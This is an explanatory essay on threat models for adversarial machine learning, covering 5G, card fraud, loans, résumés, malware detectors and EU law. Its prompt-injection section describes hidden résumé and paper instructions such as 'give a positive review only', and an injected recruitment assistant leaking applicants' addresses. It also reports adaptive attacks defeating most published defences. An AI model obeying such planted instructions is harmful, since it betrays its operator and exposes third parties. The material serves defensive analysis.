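A company has to work out who would attack its model, and why, before it can estimate what the attacks might cost. Makers of spam filters and antivirus software have had decades to do this. Phone networks, lenders and employers began using machine learning more recently. Many of the people who might mislead their models have no technical skill and never see a model's output, and some of them mean no harm. Each use needs its own threat model, which describes what these people can change, what they learn from an attempt, what they gain, and how the operator will respond.

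### A phone that can't see the model

Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks have to share limited bandwidth and power among phones, sensors, delivery drones and other devices. Operators can't do this by hand, so engineers have proposed machine learning models for many of the decisions. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, point out that the usual white-box and black-box attackers would have to break into the network first, because even the models' outputs stay inside it. They define a weaker "myopic" attacker, a subscriber who fully controls their own phone but sees nothing beyond it.

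The phone sends signals and data $x$. The operator computes features $\varphi(x)$ from them, and the model $M$ makes a prediction. The network then combines this prediction with other information $I$, such as what other phones are doing, and decides how to treat each device. If $N$ is the network's decision procedure, the attacker's phone experiences the result of

$$N\big(M(\varphi(x)),\, I\big)$$

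while a black-box attacker would see $M(\varphi(x))$ itself. In the Dagstuhl report by Biggio and colleagues, Laskov, one of the researchers behind the model, gives the signals a phone receives by radio as an example of the only feedback available. If the connection gets worse, the attacker can't tell whether their own actions or other people's caused it. They may know some of the model's features from technical reports, but they have to guess which changes will do damage.

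The attacker wants to cost the operator money. Operators contractually guarantee a certain quality of service and pay penalties if they fall short. A subscription is usually enough to connect a device, so an attacker can increase the effect by connecting more devices.

Apruzzese and colleagues tested this attacker on models for six tasks.

| Task of the model | What the attacker did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
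| Tell active use from background traffic | Sent extra packets or junk data from six devices | Large errors for three devices, small ones for the other three |
| Predict connection quality from other measurements | Reported a false signal strength | Accuracy fell significantly |
| Predict connection quality from past reports | Sent one false report a minute for ten minutes | Errors built up over time |
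| Recognise how a radio signal encodes data | Added random noise to the signal | Accuracy fell, more for a neural network than for a random forest |
| Divide transmission power among 20 devices | Reported a false location from one device | Up to 20% lower efficiency for other devices nearby |
| Assign network resources using the operator's own indicators | Connected at different times and on different days | None |

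The fifth result doesn't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, because the model gave the right answer for the locations it received, one of which was false. A test that only counts wrong predictions would have missed the attack. The attacker's connection became about 3% more efficient, and the other devices served by the same base station lost between 3% and 20%. An earlier black-box attack on the same model had reduced efficiency by up to 20%, but its attacker controlled all 20 devices.

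The first model was also open to poisoning, because operators retrain such models on recent traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues replaced part of the six devices' normal traffic in the training data with altered traffic. When they replaced at least half of that traffic, only a few percent of the training data, the retrained model did worse for the whole network.

Some of the attacks were easy to deal with. For the second task, training the model on the attacks or removing the affected features stopped the damage and reduced performance by about 1%, but the operator had to foresee which features an attacker would use. The sixth model needed no defence because the features that mattered came from the operator. False locations are harder to deal with. The operator could verify each phone's position, but the checks cost money and may cause delays that cancel the benefit of using a model.

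Apruzzese and colleagues had no access to a real 5G network with such models, so they rebuilt proposed systems from public data, some of it simulated or older than 5G. Phone companies they interviewed agreed that the attacks were feasible. The attacker's motive is the weakest part of the threat model. The paper leaves the size of the contract penalties to future work, so readers cannot compare them with the price of the phones and subscriptions. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a base station could also use a radio jammer, just as someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over.

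### Fraudsters who can't practise

Card fraud has a clearer motive. Losses worldwide reached \$33.41 billion in 2024, according to figures cited by Zeng and colleagues. A working group in the report by Biggio and colleagues said that finance may attract attackers more than image recognition does but receives far less research. The group partly blamed the difficulty of getting permission to study real systems.

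A fraudster with a stolen card gets more feedback than the myopic attacker, because the fraudster sees whether the payment goes through. But Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) observe in *FRAUD-RLA* that each attempt is a real payment. Most attacks in the literature send many test queries before submitting one finished adversarial example. A fraudster has a limited number of cards, and the bank may block a card after a failed attempt, so looking for a better method uses up cards that could have earned money with the current one.

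Lunghi and colleagues divide the features of a payment into three groups. The fraudster chooses some of them, such as the amount ($x_c$). Others they know but can't change, such as the card's fixed details ($x_k$). They usually don't know the rest ($x_u$), which summarise the past payments on that card and at that shop's terminal. If $f$ is 1 when the bank blocks a payment and 0 when it accepts, a fraudster with $t_{\max}$ attempts wants to maximise

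$$\sum_{t=1}^{t_{\max}} \Big(1 - f\big(x_c^{(t)}, x_k^{(t)}, x_u^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

Researchers who designed earlier attacks on bank models assumed that the fraudster had put malware on the victim's device and could read the payment history, which is possible but much harder than stealing a card. Lunghi and colleagues also depart from the rule that a defender should assume the attacker knows everything. They accept that a skilled fraudster might obtain the model's weights, for instance by deceiving a bank employee, but argue that few could do so often enough to threaten the system, especially since the weights keep changing. Fraudulent payments don't have to look normal to a person, because investigators see only the few that the system ranks as most suspicious.

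The test of this threat model used a program that learns from each accepted or blocked payment. The table shows its success rate on simulated payments when it had no data on the history of the card or the terminal.

| Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |

The two detectors caught similar shares of ordinary fraud, 81% and 82%, but the random forest was far better against the program. If each blocked payment also means a blocked card, the fraudster would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts against the neural network and about 228 against the random forest.

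An attacker would need many stolen cards to make four thousand attempts. The threat model includes a bank that updates its detector, but the detectors in the experiment stayed the same, so the later columns probably overstate the attack's success.

### A small change that costs too much

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the limit on distance with one on money. Let $c(x, x')$ be what it costs to turn a record $x$ into $x'$, and let $g(x')$ be what the attacker earns if $x'$ gets through. The attacker's profit, or utility, is

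$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x')$$

and they go ahead only if it reaches some minimum $\tau$. For online payments, Kireev and colleagues estimated that it costs a fraudster 10 cents to make a payment appear to come from a different kind of device, 20 cents to switch to an email address at another provider, and about \$20 to buy a different type of card on an illegal market.

Suppose a detector blocks a fraudulent payment, and the fraudster has found two ways to get it accepted: using a different type of card, or changing both the device and the email provider.

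| Change | Fields changed | Cost | Profit on a \$15 payment | Profit on a \$500 payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Type of card | 1 | \$20.00 | −\$5.00 | \$480.00 |
| Device and email provider | 2 | \$0.30 | \$14.70 | \$499.70 |

Changing the card is the smaller change in feature space, but it costs more than the \$15 fraud earns. A test that allowed the attacker to change one field would find this unprofitable attack and miss the profitable one. A single limit on cost wouldn't describe the attacker well either, because how much they will spend depends on how much they stand to gain. For the \$500 payment, both methods make money.

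Failed attempts add to the cost. If every attempt needs a new \$20 card and a share $p$ of attempts succeeds, each success costs an average of $20/p$ dollars. At the success rates for the first 300 attempts in the *FRAUD-RLA* experiment, the average is \$25 against the neural network and \$83 against the random forest, so a fraudster facing the random forest would lose money on payments of less than \$83. These figures are only illustrative because the two studies used different data. But they show a gap in the threat model of Kireev and colleagues, whose attacker pays to change a record but can query the detector for free. Their attack may have to try many records to find a good one, and a fraudster who had to test each record with a real payment would run out of cards.

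With free queries, the attacker's gain averaged about \$10 to \$125 per successful payment, depending on the model. For home loans, the average was between \$400,000 and \$600,000. Kireev and colleagues counted the whole loan as gain, which is right for a borrower who disappears with the money but far overstates the gain for one who exaggerates their income and then repays.

They also trained models to resist these attackers. Giving every attacker the same budget during training made the loan models hardly more robust, and some versions even let a profit-seeking attacker earn more. A fixed budget ignores loan size, although an attacker will spend much more to get a large loan. Training with a budget that grew with loan size worked better, and one version reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without losing accuracy.

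A defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attacker who pays \$10 for a change also resists one who pays \$20. But the bound needs regular checking. If the price of a stolen card fell from \$20 to \$2, the attack on the \$15 payment would become profitable even if the model and the fraudster's skill stayed the same.

An operator could also ignore every feature that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues measured what this costs in accuracy.

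| Task | All features | Only features the attacker can't change | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

People who run bots can buy older accounts, likes and retweets, but the detector hardly needed those features. A platform in this position can stop the attacks Kireev and colleagues modelled by dropping the features, with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the features that applicants could change, the loan model was only slightly better than guessing, so that lender has to keep using them and consider how applicants will respond.

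### Applicants who write for the machine

Employers are in much the same position, since applicants write their own résumés. One participant in the 2022 industry survey by Grosse and colleagues described applicants who used spam to do better in a recruitment system. Language models have popularized the simpler trick of hiding a message to the software in white text on a white background. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about a tenth of the résumés it scanned with AI.

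Researchers have tried the same thing on each other. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers, by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions such as "give a positive review only". The authors evidently expected some reviewers to give the papers to a language model.

These applicants resemble the myopic attacker. They control the whole document but may get no feedback except a rejection weeks later, which could have many causes. They keep trying because the trick is easy and an interview is worth a lot. The reported cases therefore show only that people think hidden text might help, and they exclude any tricks that nobody noticed.

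An employer can remove hidden text by converting each résumé to an image and reading only what a person would see. This preprocessing doesn't stop an applicant from copying phrases from the job advertisement into the visible text, or from having a language model rewrite a true work history in words the software seems to score highly. Such tailoring is hard to call an attack, but it still makes the résumé less informative.

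### People who adapt to a rule

Economists and computer scientists have a theory of this behaviour, and it doesn't treat the people involved as enemies. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) describe a game in which an institution publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change their features to satisfy it. In a slightly simplified form, a person with features $x$ chooses

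$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'} \; g\, f(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 if the rule accepts them and 0 if it doesn't, $g$ is what acceptance is worth to them, and $c$ is the cost of the change. This is almost the calculation that Kireev and colleagues attribute to a fraudster. They note that the earlier theory usually gives everyone the same gain, whereas frauds differ greatly in value.

Suppose a lender knows that people with a credit score of 600 or more usually repay, and publishes 600 as its cut-off. A loan is worth \$500 to each applicant. For \$10 a point, applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by paying to be added to a stranger's well-kept credit card account. Anyone with a score from 550 to 599 will then pay to reach 600, and the lender will accept many people it meant to refuse.

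The lender can correct for this by raising the cut-off to 650. Nobody with a true score below 600 will now find it worth paying for the extra points, so the lender accepts the same people it would have accepted if nobody had adapted. But an applicant with a true score of 610 has to spend \$400 to qualify for a loan that they could have got under the original rule without spending anything.

Some people also pay more than others for the same improvement. If each point costs an applicant \$20, they can gain at most 25 points before the loan stops being worth it. With a true score of 610, they would reach only 635, so the lender refuses a person who would have repaid. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) found that an institution that protects its accuracy in this way burdens qualified people, and that the burden can fall most heavily on already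 disadvantaged groups.

The theory assumes that people know the rule. Even if the institution keeps it secret, they can often learn it by comparing results with each other, as the spam filter's users in the industry survey did. A limit on queries per account does little to stop them if no single user needs to send many.

### Predictions that change the data

People's responses also end up in the data for the next model. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) built this into the mathematics of learning in *Performative Prediction*. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when an institution uses a model with parameters $\theta$. If the institution retrains on whatever data its last model produced, the next model is

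$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the model's error on an example $z$. A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model again.

Nobody has to be trying to fool the model for this to happen. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and the higher repayments push more borrowers into default. Without this effect, 6% of a certain group would default. Each percentage point that the bank adds to its prediction adds half a point to the true rate:

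$$\text{true rate} = 6\% + 0.5 \times \text{predicted rate}$$

The first model predicts that 6% of borrowers will default, and 9% do. The bank retrains the model, which then predicts 9%, and 10.5% default. The next model predicts 10.5%, and 11.25% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 12%. By then the bank's predictions are causing half of the defaults, but someone who checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong with it.

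The process settles because each change in the prediction causes a smaller change in the true rate. If a one-point increase in the prediction raised defaults by more than a point, each retraining would move the model further from a stable prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. How weak the response must be depends on the shape of the error function.

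This is a problem even for tests that keep data in date order, because their records come from people who were responding to the old model. A lender that tries out a new rule on last year's applications will learn how the rule treats people who had adapted to last year's rule. To find out how applicants respond to the new rule, the lender has to use it on at least some real applicants, or make assumptions about their costs and gains as in the example above.

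Concept drift may therefore rise after an update because attackers have found a weakness, honest people have adapted, or the model's own decisions have changed people's circumstances. Retraining may help in the first two cases, but in the bank example, which is the third case, it made things worse.

### Text that a language model may obey

A spam filter only labels messages as spam or not spam, so a spammer can at most cause a message to get the wrong label. An attacker can try for many more outcomes when a language-model system reads outsiders' text and then acts on it. The model receives the operator's instructions and the outsider's text as one stream of words, and it may follow an instruction anywhere in that stream. Placing instructions in the text to exploit this is called prompt injection. The attack is indirect if the instructions are in a web page, email or document that the system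 reads for someone else.

Prompt injection changes which goals an attacker can achieve. It hardly changes $\Phi$, the set of inputs the attacker can produce, because a job applicant could always write anything in a résumé. Suppose a recruitment assistant reads résumés, searches other applicants' files and sends emails. A hidden sentence in one résumé might get its author an interview. It might also let the author use the assistant's permissions, without breaking into anything, to have everyone else's home addresses emailed to them.

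The same risk can arise in malware detection. Trident, a detector by Saul and colleagues, gives a language model reports on what programs do, and malware authors choose many of the file names and commands in those reports.

Defences against prompt injection have performed much better in their original evaluations than against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these, the original evaluations had found that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and people who looked for weaknesses by hand. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

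Many defences for image classifiers also failed once somebody designed an attack for them. The study's 90% success rate doesn't necessarily apply to hidden messages in résumés, because its attacks could try many versions and see the results, while an applicant usually gets one try and no explanation. But if the employer uses a commercial model that anyone can rent, an applicant can test messages on it before applying, and one that works can spread to thousands of other people within days.

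An operator who can't stop every injection can still limit what an injection achieves. If the model that reads résumés can't see other people's files or send email, an attacker can at most obtain a better score for themselves. In the terms used for fraud, these restrictions reduce the attacker's gain $g$ instead of raising the cost of the attack. They also make the system less useful, so operators are tempted to give it more permissions later. Adding permissions changes the threat model, even if the language model stays the same.

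### Who counts as an attacker

A system's operator usually writes the threat model, and so decides who appears in it as the attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) object that adversarial techniques are neutral and that people can use them against harmful systems, such as face recognition in the hands of oppressive governments. People can also use them to protect personal photographs. Before posting a picture, its owner adds changes too small to see, which disrupt image generators so that any fake made from it looks unrealistic. This is technically an evasion attack, but it would be odd to call the person in the photograph the attacker and the person making the fake the victim.

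The owner of a model may also use an attack. Al-Maliki and colleagues describe companies that plant a backdoor in their own model so they can prove it is theirs if somebody copies it. The method is the same as in poisoning, but it works only against someone who steals the model.

The CERT Coordination Center defines a vulnerability in terms of a security policy, which supports part of their argument because a policy can be unjust. A protester who hides from an unlawful surveillance system violates its operator's policy, and a researcher who makes the system more robust helps the operator. Kireev and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can offer redress to people harmed by a classifier. These people may have no other remedy, particularly if they can't appeal or find out why the system refused them.

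There are also good arguments against gaming a system. The people who do it decide for themselves whether the system has treated them unfairly, and almost anyone it rejects can believe that it has. Their success often harms other people. When hidden text moves one résumé up the list, an honest one moves down, and when a lender raises its cut-off to allow for inflated scores, applicants who inflated nothing have to pay or go without. Anyone can also use a published technique. If a change to a photograph could stop software from recognising a face, a similar change might stop a platform from recognising an image of abuse.

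Al-Maliki and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring that a beneficial use not introduce new harm to society. That aim is reasonable, but the requirement restricts how people use a technique, and the person who publishes the technique has little control over that.

Resistance of this kind may also protect people less than they expect. Someone who posts an altered photograph can't change the copies that others have saved, and the developer of the next image generator can study the alteration and train a model that ignores it. People may therefore be worse off if the apparent protection persuades them to post more pictures.

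The two sides agree more about the facts than about the word "attacker". To predict what its model will do, an operator needs to record that applicants can hide text or pay for a higher score, but it can do so without deciding that they are criminals. Whether it should try to stop them is a separate question that depends on what they are doing. A borrower who pays off a debt to raise their score has become a better risk, so the lender has nothing to defend against. One who pays to be added to a stranger's account has made the score less accurate, and the lender could fix this by ignoring such accounts. One who forges a payslip has committed fraud. All three change their features to get a different result, and a detector that looks only at the features may not be able to tell them apart.

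## How to write a threat model and decide when to revise it

Once an operator has decided whom to defend against, someone has to write down the threat model in enough detail for others to test it. Several published methods can help. They cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and access thoroughly, but most barely address the limits set by real objects or the effects of time.

### What the published methods cover

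Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing the attacker's view of every component of a system, not just its model. An attacker may know a classifier perfectly but not know how the system prepares its inputs. The writer should also specify whether "access" means reading something or changing it, and exactly what output the attacker receives. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box" because papers use them inconsistently. In one paper they reviewed, a white-box attacker knows the model but not its training data, while another paper calls an attacker with almost the same knowledge "gray-box".

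The writer then weighs the costs to the attacker and the defender. An attack is very likely if it brings a large benefit for little effort. Its likelihood and the damage it would do determine the risk, and the defender adds a countermeasure if the risk justifies its cost. Apruzzese and colleagues want the attacker's costs to include human work, which researchers could roughly estimate from the time it takes to write the attack's code. But they grade likelihood, damage and cost only in broad terms such as low and high, so two careful people could grade the same system differently.

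Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, turn such judgements into scores. The owner of a system chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions about the system, what that attacker could reach, and how much harm each kind of attack would do. FRAME then scores a fixed list of attacks. For an attack $a$ that someone carries out digitally, the likelihood is

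$$L(a) = F(a) \times R(a)$$

where $F$ is the attack's feasibility according to the answers, scaled from 0 to 1, and $R$ is its average success rate in published papers on similar systems. If the attack also has a physical version, such as a printed pattern held up to a camera, FRAME combines the two likelihoods. Multiplying the result by the impact and by 10 gives a score out of 10. For example, a purely digital attack with a feasibility of 0.75, a success rate of 80% and an impact of 0.9 scores 5.4.

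The arithmetic behind FRAME's scores needs checking before use. The printed formula for impact probably lacks a "1 −", because it gives a smaller result as the harm gets worse, while the text describes the opposite. The most feasible attack on a system also always gets a feasibility of 1, because the scale runs from the system's least feasible attack to its most feasible. A defence that made every attack harder could therefore leave the top score unchanged. FRAME can rank the attacks on one system, but it is less suited to showing whether the system has become safer.

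The adjustment for defences has a similar problem. If retraining the model on attacks cuts the success rate to 30%, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by 0.3, which lowers it from 5.4 to 1.6. But the old score already included the original success rate of 80%. Replacing that 80% with 30% gives 2.0 instead.

The success rates come from papers published since 2010, 56% of them on computer vision. A language model extracted the figures, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Even an accurately extracted record can be misleading, because the 2020 Android attack would presumably enter the collection with its uncorrected success rate of 100%.

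Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use, including a malware classifier for email. The developers and researchers who had answered the questions said whether they agreed that the top five attacks were the most serious. Three experts then discussed each result and rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. Everyone had already seen FRAME's ranking, which may have influenced them. A stricter test would have had the experts rank the attacks first. Nobody compared the ranking with attacks that later occurred. The ratings are useful evidence that the rankings seemed reasonable to specialists, but they don't show that the rankings predict attacks.

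NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives writers a common vocabulary. For models that make predictions, it lists six attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of new inputs, control of source code, query access, and a limit on whether the attacker can choose training labels. Each attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so two organisations can check that they mean the same thing. It helps to record the edition too, since NIST plans to correct an error on the first page of the index of these codes in a later update.

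MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, arranged by tactic, the purpose each step serves in a longer attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* places evasion and poisoning in the middle of such a sequence and criticises researchers for skipping the earlier steps. It proposes asking what an attacker would need beforehand, whether having it would reveal a larger security problem, and whether that problem has a known solution.

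The paper applies these questions to a published attack on software for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows everything about the detector and at least part of the week's access log. A week contains about 82,500 accesses, so 30% of the log is nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only about 140 in a week. Someone in the IT department might have the whole log, but could probably bypass the detector altogether. A threat model's entry for "access" should pass this kind of check.

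The table shows how three of the methods handle the issues that caused the most trouble in the experiments. ATLAS isn't in the table because it is a catalogue, and a writer who uses it has to supply all four entries.

| Method | Limits of real objects | Duration of the attack | Retraining schedule | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-driven (Apruzzese and colleagues) | Partly: the attacker may submit arbitrary inputs only if that is possible in reality | Human effort, but not duration | No | No |
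| FRAME | No | No | One question, with answers from "always" to "very rarely" | No |
| NIST taxonomy | Explained in the text, but not a category | Only whether the attack occurs in training or in use | No category | No, but NIST intends to update the taxonomy |

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) is older but does better on one point, because it makes the attacker's time and effort one of its four categories of attack. It also advises companies to manage risk continuously over a model's life. This is sensible, but companies can easily postpone it without a set date or a list of events that should prompt a review.

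FRAME's expert reviewers noticed another gap and suggested adding a question about the number of queries.

### A completed threat model

The threat model below is for an invented Android app store that scans every app before publishing it. The detector examines the file without running it, and the store retrains it on the first day of each month. The main attackers are criminals who want to distribute a password stealer. The store's records are also invented, but the research is real.

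| Entry | Statement | Evidence | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get any working copy of the password stealer accepted; each one earns about \$3,000 | 40 past cases at the store | A change in the price of stolen passwords |
| Feasible changes | Anything, including new source code; the store's tests cover only added and disguised components | Malware writers have their own source code; DroidBreaker made edits of the tested kind | A tool that automatically rewrites whole apps |
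| Required function | The app installs, runs on current phones and sends passwords to the attacker | Past cases, checked on a phone | Attackers submit a harmless app that downloads the malicious part later |
| Plausibility and preprocessing | Analysts look at 1% of submissions; the detector removes no code before scanning | The store's procedures | More manual checks, or a new clean-up step |
| Knowledge and access | The attacker knows roughly which features matter, can train a substitute, and sees only "accepted" or "rejected" | The store's design; studies of malware authors on public scanners | A leaked model, or rejection notices that give reasons |
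| Skill | One person needs up to 12 days to adapt a published attack | The third-placed contestant in the phishing contest finished on day 12 | A tool that does the work in hours |
| Query and time budget | Ten accounts at \$25 each, three submissions per account per day, for 30 days | Account prices on illegal markets | Cheaper accounts or higher limits |
| Label delay | 40 days from acceptance to a confirmed label | Dates in the past cases | More analysts, or fewer reports from users |
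| Defender's response | Remove the app, close the account, and add the app to the next monthly retraining | Written procedure and a yearly drill | A missed retraining, or a new source of training data |

Some of this evidence is weak. The 40 past cases include only malware that the store discovered, so the attackers who earned the most may be missing. The contest involved phishing pages, not Android apps, and one person's result is a poor guide to how long others would need. If the store records these weaknesses in the table, it can see where it needs better evidence.

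The second row separates what the attacker can do from what the store has tested. Without that distinction, a reader could conclude from a good test result that the detector also withstands attackers who rewrite their source code.

The entries also have to make sense together. The ten accounts allow 30 submissions a day, or 900 in a month. DroidBreaker usually needed no more than ten queries per app, so an attacker with a comparable tool could disguise about three apps on the first day, and monthly retraining will rarely interrupt the attack. The accounts cost \$250 and one success earns \$3,000, so a single success more than covers their cost.

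Retraining still limits how long a successful disguise remains useful. Suppose the store accepts a disguised app on 3 March. It confirms that the app is malicious 40 days later, on 12 April, and removes it. But the detector learns from the app only on 1 May, so new copies with the same disguise could get through for 59 days. If the label delay is $D$ days, the store retrains every $T$ days, and confirmations arrive at random times between retrainings, the average is about

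$$D + \frac{T}{2}$$

With $D = 40$ and $T = 30$, that is 55 days. Retraining weekly would reduce it to 43.5 days, while confirming labels within 10 days and still retraining monthly would reduce it to 25. This store should therefore pay for faster labels before more frequent retraining. The calculation assumes that the detector can recognise the disguise after one confirmed example, which may be optimistic.

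### How quickly an assumption about skill can age

The entry for skill is probably the least stable, because software may soon do much of the work that took a contestant days. In a related measurement, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI models carry out attack tasks without help. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

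In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The two estimates diverge quickly. Starting from 16 minutes, doubling every 8 months gives about 45 minutes after a year, while doubling every 4.7 months gives about 94. A company that used the November figure to plan for 2026 would have had to correct its plan within three months.

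These numbers are uncertain. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer show where those models begin to fail. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task to keep the results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do with a higher limit. The trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single earlier model only moves the estimate from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0.

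More importantly for the app store, AISI did not measure evasion of detectors. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, such as by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. In a separate test, models attacked small simulated company networks, but they started with access to the network and nobody was defending it. A model that can take over such a network may or may not be able to get malware past a classifier and keep the malware working, so the store can't replace "12 days" with a figure calculated from AISI's trend.

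The measurements give the store a reason to check the entry soon. Writing an attack tool takes programming and reverse engineering, and the head of AI at Sophos had called the engineering the expensive part of evading a detector. To measure the change directly, the store could give a tester the same detector, the same malicious apps and a current AI model, then record how many apps evade the detector and still work, and how many hours the tester spent. Repeating this every few months would show whether 12 days is still a reasonable assumption.

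### Events and fixed dates

Direct evidence on when to revise a threat model is hard to find, but studies of particular attacks and updates show that some events deserve an immediate review.

One such event is a rise in what an attack is worth. ID.me verified identities for several US state agencies that paid unemployment benefits. According to NIST, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else, to claim benefits that the government had introduced during the pandemic. The threat could grow without anyone discovering a new weakness in face recognition, because there was suddenly more money to steal.

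Changes on the defender's side can also be a reason to revise the threat model. In *REPLICANT*, updating a hardened detector for drift made it easier to attack. A new source of training data may let in new attackers or teach the detector irrelevant patterns, as mixing app stores did in Arp and colleagues' test.

An AI model that attackers use can change without getting a new name. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, and no model had completed that network before. A company that reviews its threat model only when a developer announces a new product could miss such a change.

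An incident is the clearest reason to review a threat model, but by then the attack has already happened. Demonstrations against similar products give earlier warning, and ATLAS is a good place to find them. It describes how researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real system. According to NIST, cases of this kind showed weaknesses without leading to real attacks, but a company with a similar filter could still test whether the method works on its own product.

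Revising a threat model only in response to events works poorly for gradual changes, such as the falling price of stolen accounts, and fails when nobody notices the event. LeakerLocker, for example, was in VirusTotal's collection for about eight months before it spread. Setting a fixed review date addresses both problems, but a change that occurs just after an annual review won't be considered until the next one, almost a year later.

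Suppose relevant changes happen at random times and a company's staff notice 70% of them at once. If the company revises its threat model only when staff notice a change, the other 30% never lead to a revision. If it relies only on an annual review, changes wait six months on average. If it revises the threat model when staff notice a change and also reviews it every three months, only the unnoticed 30% wait, for six weeks on average. The average wait over all changes is then about two weeks, assuming each review finds what the staff missed.

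The entries don't all need the same review date. The app store might check account prices and attacker skill every three months, since AISI's estimate lasted no longer than that. It might check the required function once a year. It shouldn't rewrite the whole threat model after each monthly retraining, but could wait until the attack tests on a new version give worse results or no longer resemble the attacks the store sees.

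### The duty in European law

For some systems, security against these attacks will become a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs.

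The article sets no acceptable success rate for attacks, no query budget and no review date. A provider's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which seems hard to show without a threat model. Article 9 separately requires regular and systematic review of the risks, but does not specify how often.

The Act lists systems that select job applicants or assess people's credit as high-risk, so the duty will cover many of the employers' and lenders' models that applicants try to influence. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the list doesn't include ordinary malware and spam filters. Most of the detectors in the security experiments would therefore fall outside Article 15.

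The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.
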